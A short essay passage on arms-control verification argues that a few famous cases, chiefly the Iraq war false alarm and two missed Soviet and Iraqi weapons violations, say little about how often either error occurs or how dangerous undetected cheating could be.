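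### Why a few famous cases settle so little

The known costs of false alarms add up to much more than those of missed violations, but that comparison depends almost entirely on the Iraq war. The remaining false alarm led to nine months of tension and cost some food aid.

The cases also can't be used to estimate how often either error happens. We know about the two missed violations because a lost war and a defector eventually exposed them. If chance events like these expose half of all serious violations, two known cases suggest about four in total, but if they expose a tenth, the total is about 20. Many false alarms are missing as well, because inspectors and diplomats resolve most of their suspicions privately.

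Past cases also can't show how much harm a missed violation would do if it gave the violator a decisive victory. The Soviet Union's rivals kept their nuclear deterrent, and Iraq's enemies were far stronger than Iraq, so both violators could cheat for years without gaining a decisive advantage. Even for weapons like these, two missed violations that didn't end in catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If every missed violation had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a one in four chance of two in a row passing safely.
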